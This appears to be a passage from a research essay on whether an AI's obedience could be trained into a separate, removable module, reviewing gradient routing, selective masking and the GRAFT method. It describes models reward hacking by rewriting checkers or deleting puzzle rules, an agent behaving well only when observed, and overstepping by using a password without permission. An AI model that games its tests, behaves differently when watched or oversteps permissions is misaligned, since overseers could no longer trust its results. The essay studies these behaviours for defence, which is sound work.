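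### Whether the parts of obedience meet the condition

Ordinary training data probably leaves out some extreme combinations of authority and wording. System prompts mostly contain explicit instructions, while documents a model reads for a user seldom contain forceful orders. If the theory applies, developers could make a network more likely to store authority separately from wording by adding to the training data both gentle requests from people in charge and forceful orders from strangers. They might not need many examples, because the range of combinations matters more than how often each one appears.

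The decision to obey is harder to separate from the speaker's authority. Suppose the bakery data contains three equally common cases: the manager gives an order and the assistant obeys, the manager chats, and a customer chats. Let s₁ be 1 if the speaker lacks authority and 0 otherwise, and let s₂ be 1 if the assistant obeys and 0 otherwise. After we subtract each variable's mean, both have a minimum of −1/3, and their product has a mean of −1/9. If w₁ and w₂ are both −1, the left side of the condition is 1/9 − 2/9 = −1/9 and the right side is 2/9. The condition fails, so the theory predicts some mixed neurons.

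The missing combination is obeying a person who has no authority, which the definition of obedience rules out. But the assistant can do what someone without authority asks, such as handing customers the bread they ask for. The training data could therefore include every combination of authority and doing what someone asks. On this theory, training is more likely to produce separate neurons for recognising authority and for carrying out requests than for obedience itself.

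Language models don't fully match the theory's assumptions, because many of their neurons can have negative activity, and so can the entries of the residual stream. The theory also covers only modularity by unit, not by direction.

### Sparsity and competition

Developers could also change the training objective to favour separation. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained small networks on five arithmetic rules at once, including a + b, ab and a(a + b). They added a penalty proportional to the total absolute size of the weights, which drives many weights towards zero. After training, they silenced each weight in turn and recorded which rules it affected. For each rule, they kept only the weights with the largest effects, at most about a quarter of the total, and silenced the rest.

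Without the penalty, the weights that Shi and colleagues kept reproduced the rule incompletely. With a fairly strong penalty, a much smaller set of weights performed the rule almost as well as the whole network, but performed the other rules less well. The researchers also scored how concentrated each weight's influence was on particular rules. In the deepest hidden layer, the median score rose from 0.277 without the penalty to 0.883 with it, while the first layer remained largely shared. A penalty on squared weights, which shrinks weights without removing them, produced much less specialisation.

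The design made specialisation easier, because each rule had its own set of outputs, and weights near those outputs would be expected to serve one rule. Obedience has no output of its own in a language model, since it affects the same words that convey recipes, jokes and computer code. A very small transformer gave similar results, but its five rules also had separate outputs.

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, make groups of neurons compete. They divide a layer into 4, 8 or 16 groups, and for each image they keep only the group with the strongest response. Two terms in the training objective encourage a clear winner for each image and prevent the same group from winning every time:

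routing loss = average uncertainty about the winner for each image − uncertainty about the winner across all images

With two groups, the best possible loss is 0 − 1 = −1 bit, which occurs when every image has a clear winner and each group wins half the time. If one group always wins, the loss is 0 − 0 = 0. If the groups are evenly matched on every image, it is 1 − 1 = 0.

On a set of 100 kinds of object, this reduced accuracy by about one percentage point. Kinds from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same group about three times as often as they would by chance. Rossigneux and Haroun contrast this with an earlier method that penalised connections between groups, which reduced accuracy without making the groups specialise. They also found that when all the groups stayed active during training, they specialised but relied on one another and did not work well alone.

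Competition produces modules, but the developer doesn't choose what each one does. The image modules specialised by subject matter, as did most of the groups of neurons that Han and colleagues found in language models. Competition in a language model might therefore produce one module for cookery and another for law, with obedience stored separately in each. To get a single module for obedience across subjects, developers would probably have to specify which examples should train it.

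### Choosing which weights an example can change

Gradient routing lets researchers choose which parts of a network learn from each example. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, which indicates how every weight should change to improve the answer. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply parts of this gradient by a mask that depends on the example. A mask value of 1 leaves the gradient unchanged, and 0 blocks it. The network still processes the example as usual, so the mask affects only which weights the example updates.

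In one experiment, researchers trained a language model with 303 million parameters and sent the corrections for the word "California" through a single entry of the residual stream in several layers. After training, that entry was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not routed those words. Increasing the entry's value made the model write about California. The researchers chose where to place the concept before training, while most steering research has to search for a direction afterwards.

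Cloud and colleagues call this wider effect absorption. It could work as follows. Suppose a model's skill in biology is r + f, where r is an ordinary weight and f is one that the researchers will later remove. Both start at 0, and the training target is 1. A labelled biology example can change only f, which rises to 1. An unlabelled biology example can change both weights, but if it comes second, the model already answers correctly and neither weight changes. Removing f then removes the skill. If the unlabelled example had come first, r and f would each have risen to 0.5, and removing f would have left half the skill.

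Early experiments did not always separate knowledge cleanly. In a model with 700 million parameters, the researchers routed 20 words related to virology into designated neurons and then deleted those neurons. Prediction error rose by 1.69 on biology texts but by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion at first did more damage outside the target subject. The researchers then retrained the model briefly on ordinary text, and afterwards on two biology examples to test whether the knowledge would return. The remaining increases were 0.18 for biology and 0.03 for ordinary text, so the knowledge was partly separable, but only after retraining.

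### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method by masking the gradients of the weights themselves and by training the network to work without the removable part. They set aside a few neurons and attention heads in each layer for the subject they wanted to remove. The next step depends on each training example's label.

| Example | While the network processes it | Weights that can change |
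|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | All weights are active | Only the removable weights, because the method sets the gradients of the others to zero |
| Labelled as another subject | The method sets the removable weights to zero | Only the other weights |
| Unlabelled | All weights are active | All weights |

After training, the researchers permanently set the removable weights to zero. The network should still function, because it has already practised without them.

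They first tried to remove Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. In one run they left 20 per cent of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The remaining weights learned as much Spanish from this text as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, about 0.7 per cent as many. This proportion was smaller in larger models, although the largest in this comparison had only 64 million parameters.

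They then removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general knowledge, this model knew less biology than models trained without the biology articles, probably because those models still learned some biology from other articles. The method needed about 5 or 6 per cent more computing to reach the same general performance. The removal was fairly hard to reverse. Retraining on biology took 350 steps to restore the original performance, the same as for a model that had never seen articles on biology or related subjects. A model that had unlearned biology after training needed only 50 steps.

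*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended routing to several removable modules around a shared core. One of its models had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on one of these subjects always updated that subject's module, but updated the core only half the time. The researchers also switched on a random module during some of the general training, so that the core would work with or without it.

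They measured what remained as the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would give the same performance. With half the data unlabelled, removing modules reduced the fraction to 0.60 for the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for models trained without the labelled texts on those subjects. A model at 0.60 can still predict much of the subject's text, partly because general knowledge of language helps with any subject. In another experiment, gradually turning a module up from zero restored performance on its subject without changing performance on general text.

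When the labels were complete, the method closely matched the results of leaving the data out of training, in models with up to five billion parameters. Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible when wanted and unwanted abilities overlap heavily. They also don't know whether the separation would survive instruction tuning or other post-training. This is especially important for obedience, because a model learns much of its tendency to obey in post-training.

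### Routing a behaviour

Obedience is a disposition to act, so knowledge of biology is a poor model for it. Cloud and colleagues tried routing behaviour in a small agent that moved around a grid and could finish on a diamond or a ghost. They wanted it to choose diamonds, but could see where it finished in only some of its attempts. They routed what it learned from each observed outcome to one of two modules, then used only the diamond module. This gave useful results even when they observed as few as 1 per cent of the squares. When trained with ordinary rewards and penalties instead, the agent learned to avoid ghosts when observed and seek them otherwise.

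*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies routing to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. The method, GRAFT, adds two adapters, which are small sets of new neurons, to a pretrained model whose original weights stay fixed. During training, an imperfect monitor checks for cheating. After training, the developers remove one adapter and keep the other.

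| Attempt | Active adapters | Adapters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects cheating | Both | Only the removable one, from a doubled gradient |
| The monitor detects nothing | Both | Both |
| Separate practice in which cheating is impossible | Only the kept one | Only the kept one |

The monitor doesn't affect the score in this version, so the model has no incentive to hide its cheating. Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B with an arithmetic puzzle. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, then submit its solution and a program to check that solution. It could cheat by submitting a program that accepted any solution, by deleting the rule that each number could appear only once, or by changing the puzzle. The monitor detected only the first of these cheats.

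Penalising the detected trick eliminated it, but the model then deleted the rule in about 26 per cent of its attempts. When the researchers trained two adapters without routing and removed one, the model still cheated about 22 per cent of the time. With GRAFT, the model cheated in up to 38 per cent of attempts before the researchers removed the adapter, and almost never afterwards. The share of puzzles it solved honestly was also about 16 percentage points higher than before this training.

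The puzzle doesn't show whether removing the adapter also removes kinds of cheating that the monitor misses, because the model learned only the detectable trick during GRAFT training. Six simpler environments give better evidence. In one, a model with 135 million parameters answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and earned extra reward for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor missed "indeed". Penalties taught the model to use "indeed" consistently, whereas GRAFT reduced both detected and undetected cheating. However, the researchers also trained the kept adapter with some penalties in these environments, so the reduction was not due to routing alone.

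GRAFT still depends on what the monitor detects. It fails if the removable adapter learns only the detected kinds of cheating and the kept adapter learns the rest. Useful skills can also end up in the removable adapter, because honest attempts update both. In some settings the model cheated so often that it produced no honest attempts to learn from. Ward and colleagues suggest absorption as one possible reason GRAFT works, but their evidence is weak because gradients in their exploratory tests did not separate clearly between the two adapters, although they had in Shilov and colleagues' work.

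### Refusing to cheat on request

The largest experiment trained Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the attempts involved cheating, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. They then tested each version of the model on 99 new tasks, once normally and once with a prompt telling it to cheat. With that prompt, the model trained with GRAFT never cheated, while the untrained model and a model trained only on honest attempts each cheated on about 30 per cent of tasks. A version with both adapters but no routing cheated on roughly 80 per cent.

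This result is impressive as a way of removing a behaviour, but less so as a way of improving obedience. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a model that won't cheat when told to is not following the user's instructions, which may be undesirable. A developer checking whether a set of tests has loopholes can legitimately ask a model to exploit them. An obedient model would do so for the developer but not for a contractor hoping to pass off unfinished work. Removing the adapter stopped the cheating without distinguishing between such requests.

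The result also has practical limits. The researchers trained with each method only once and chose the labelled examples at random, whereas real monitors tend to miss particular kinds of cheating. Without the prompt to cheat, most methods had cheating rates below about 5 per cent. These included the version without routing, which also solved more tasks correctly than GRAFT.

### Why obedience is harder to route

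Biology made up 3.7 per cent of the Wikipedia tokens, and the four removable subjects in Roland and colleagues' main experiment together made up 1 per cent of the general data. Nearly every post-training example, however, contains an instruction. If developers sent all of these examples to an obedience module, the module would also learn cooking, programming and etiquette, because following an instruction always involves doing a specific task. Removing the module might then remove most of what makes the model useful.

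Labelling fewer examples would cause the opposite problem, because the rest of the network would learn to follow instructions from the unlabelled ones. Leaving the instructions out might not prevent this, since the models described earlier learned to follow instructions from answers alone. Absorption would help only if some recognisable feature distinguished obeying from giving a suitable answer, and there may be no such feature when a single user asks for a cake recipe.

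It is also unclear what a model should do without its obedience module. A model without its biology module can still discuss history, but one without obedience might ignore every request, or keep answering because good answers usually follow requests in text. Neither result would show that the module contained respect for authority. Even a model that ignored every request could do so because it no longer understood them.

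Developers could choose a narrower target, such as how a speaker's authority affects what the model does. They could write pairs of scenes that differ only in who gives the instruction. The rest of the network would then learn about baking, while the module learned whose instruction should prevail. The theory of Dorrell and colleagues also supports this split.

Developers could also route overstepping, such as using a password without permission, into an adapter that they later remove. Like reward hacking, overstepping is rarer than obedience, and monitors can detect some of it. But a model that never oversteps may still ignore legitimate orders, so this method would produce only part of obedience. It would also fail for kinds of overstepping that the monitor missed and the adapter did not learn to represent.

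### A training experiment for obedience

Researchers could test the narrower target by adding a task adapter and an authority adapter to a pretrained model and keeping its original weights fixed. They would first train the task adapter on ordinary requests from one speaker, with the authority adapter switched off. They would then train the authority adapter, with the task adapter active but fixed, on scenes in which a manager and a customer give conflicting instructions or the manager gives an order she has no right to give. Swapping the speakers' names, instructions and order of speaking would prevent the authority adapter from relying on them.

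If the training succeeded, removing the authority adapter would change some results and leave others alone.

| Test | With both adapters | Without the authority adapter |
|---|---|---|
| One person makes an ordinary request | The model carries it out | The model carries it out equally well |
| The manager and a customer disagree | It follows the manager | It follows each about equally often |
| The manager orders it to lie about nuts | It declines | It treats the order like any other request for the same lie |
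| Someone asks who is in charge | It answers correctly | It still answers correctly |

The last row would test whether the adapter contains a connection to the model's knowledge of authority rather than the knowledge itself. If the model could also no longer identify who was in charge, the adapter would have come to store some of that knowledge or disrupted the model's use of it.

Removing an adapter wouldn't by itself show that developers could adjust obedience. The researchers should also retrain only the authority adapter to recognise a new deputy manager, then check that the model follows the deputy within the right limits. The model's honesty, courtesy and skill should stay the same, and the change should carry over to a deputy in a hospital or on a ship. Training the same adapters without routing would show how much of the separation came from routing and how much from having two adapters.

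They should also check for leakage by removing the authority adapter and retraining the model on conflicts between speakers. If it relearns whom to follow from far fewer examples than a model that has never seen such conflicts, the task adapter has probably learned something about authority too. Finally, they should put the adapter back, let ordinary post-training change every weight, and repeat the tests, since developers keep training their models and the separation would have to persist through further training.
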